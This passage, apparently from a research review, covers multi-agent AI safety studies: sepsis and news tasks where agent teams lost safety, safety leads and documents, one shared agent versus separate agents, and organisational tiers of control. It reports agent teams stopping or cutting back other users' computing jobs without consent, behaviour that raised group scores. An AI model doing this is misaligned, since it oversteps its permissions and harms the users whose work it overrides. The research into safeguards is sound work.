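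The task's two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

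Teams generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A model's general ability was therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave.

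Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and three forms of review: separate reviewers, programmers who checked each other's work, and a manager who checked everything. They also explicitly told reviewers to look for safety problems. None of these reliably closed the gap, although chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task.

Two other measures did better. In the first, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. In the second, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases a program caught, in percentage points, than a program from an ordinary team. The last column shows this difference after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

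| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 (could be zero) |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be zero) | 3.2 (could be zero) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 (could be zero) |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped because someone tested the whole program and dealt with the problems. The document's benefit hardly changes, so the document probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. Each measure helped unevenly on its own. Combining them was the most reliable approach on both tasks, though Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

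The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the measures themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed or fixed harm, and it knew how each run had turned out. It was instructed not to let the outcome affect its judgement, but the outcome may have done so anyway. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

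A safety lead has more power than the elected leaders at the lake, who could only propose limits. In a mixed group, the choice of model for the job would matter a great deal. A weak lead might overlook a problem or let a stronger colleague argue it away, while a strong lead that behaved badly could alter everyone's work.

### One agent for everyone

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. Paliskara and colleagues asked whether such people would do better with a single shared agent. Besides the shared orders, they tested scenarios in which researchers share a computing budget, programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, and patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic. The table compares separate agents with a shared one, listing results for Claude Opus 5 before those for Claude Sonnet 5.

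| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

With the shared orders, a single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. Direct messages did not always help the teams. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%) in the runs available for comparison.

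Using a single agent also prevents one user's agent from overriding another's. In the computing setting, teams of GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the group's score would reward the interference.

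Separate agents could catch up with a single agent if they had the right help, which differed between settings. For the computing budget, teams with a lead told to put the most valuable work first outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight users. With the code, a lead and a stated order of priority brought teams to 97%, but Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order alone. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic results to 95% and 92%. Putting a lead in charge of checkout did not improve the shared orders, where the problem was unread messages. Some of these teams mainly lacked a piece of information, like the fishers that needed only the universalization prompt.

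A shared agent could also protect people whose own agent is a poor negotiator, since nobody would be bargaining against a stronger model. Paliskara and colleagues did not test this, because each team they compared ran on a single model. Everyone would also have to trust the shared agent with all of their private information, and no other agent would be there to notice if it favoured someone.

### When agents belong to different organisations

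Most of these safeguards require someone with authority over all the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by who has that authority.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. It can appoint a safety lead, rewrite instructions, keep complete logs and replace a model that behaves badly. In the second tier, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can retrain another's agent, but the platform could verify identities, enforce contracts or require an agent to read its messages before it places an order. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can still control its own agent, for example by training it to judge persuasion well, but otherwise depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

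Reid and colleagues write that researchers and standards bodies still need to develop standards for agent identity and methods for evaluating groups of agents. Without identity standards, an agent with a bad record could return under a new name, so even the modest benefit of reputation in *CoopEval* would be hard to reproduce on the open internet. The report is an analysis of risks and controls, not an experiment, so it is more useful for deciding who could apply a safeguard than for judging how well one would work.

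### Which tests used mixed groups

| Safeguard | Influence it addresses | How researchers tested it | Mixed group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear identities with records of behaviour | Impersonation and repeated exploitation | Reputation games in *CoopEval*, without a separate test of identity checks | Yes |
| Traceable logs | Deception and threats, after they happen | Not as a safeguard, although Paliskara and colleagues used logs to find a fault | No |
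| Reading messages before acting | Requests that an agent overlooks | Reruns of failed shared orders by Paliskara and colleagues | No |
| Balanced persuasion training | Good and bad persuasion | Question answering by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Yes, in pairs |
| Repeated play, mediators and contracts | Exploitation by selfish partners | Four games in *CoopEval* | Yes |
| Laws written by agents | Overfishing, and others copying it | A modified fishery by Rehm | No |
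| Safety lead and safety document | Neglect when nobody feels responsible | Software and consulting tasks by Srinivasan and colleagues | No |
| One agent for all users | Conflict between different people's agents | Four settings with a shared resource by Paliskara and colleagues | No |
| Rules shared by several organisations | Harm that no single organisation can control | Analysis only, by Reid and colleagues | No test |
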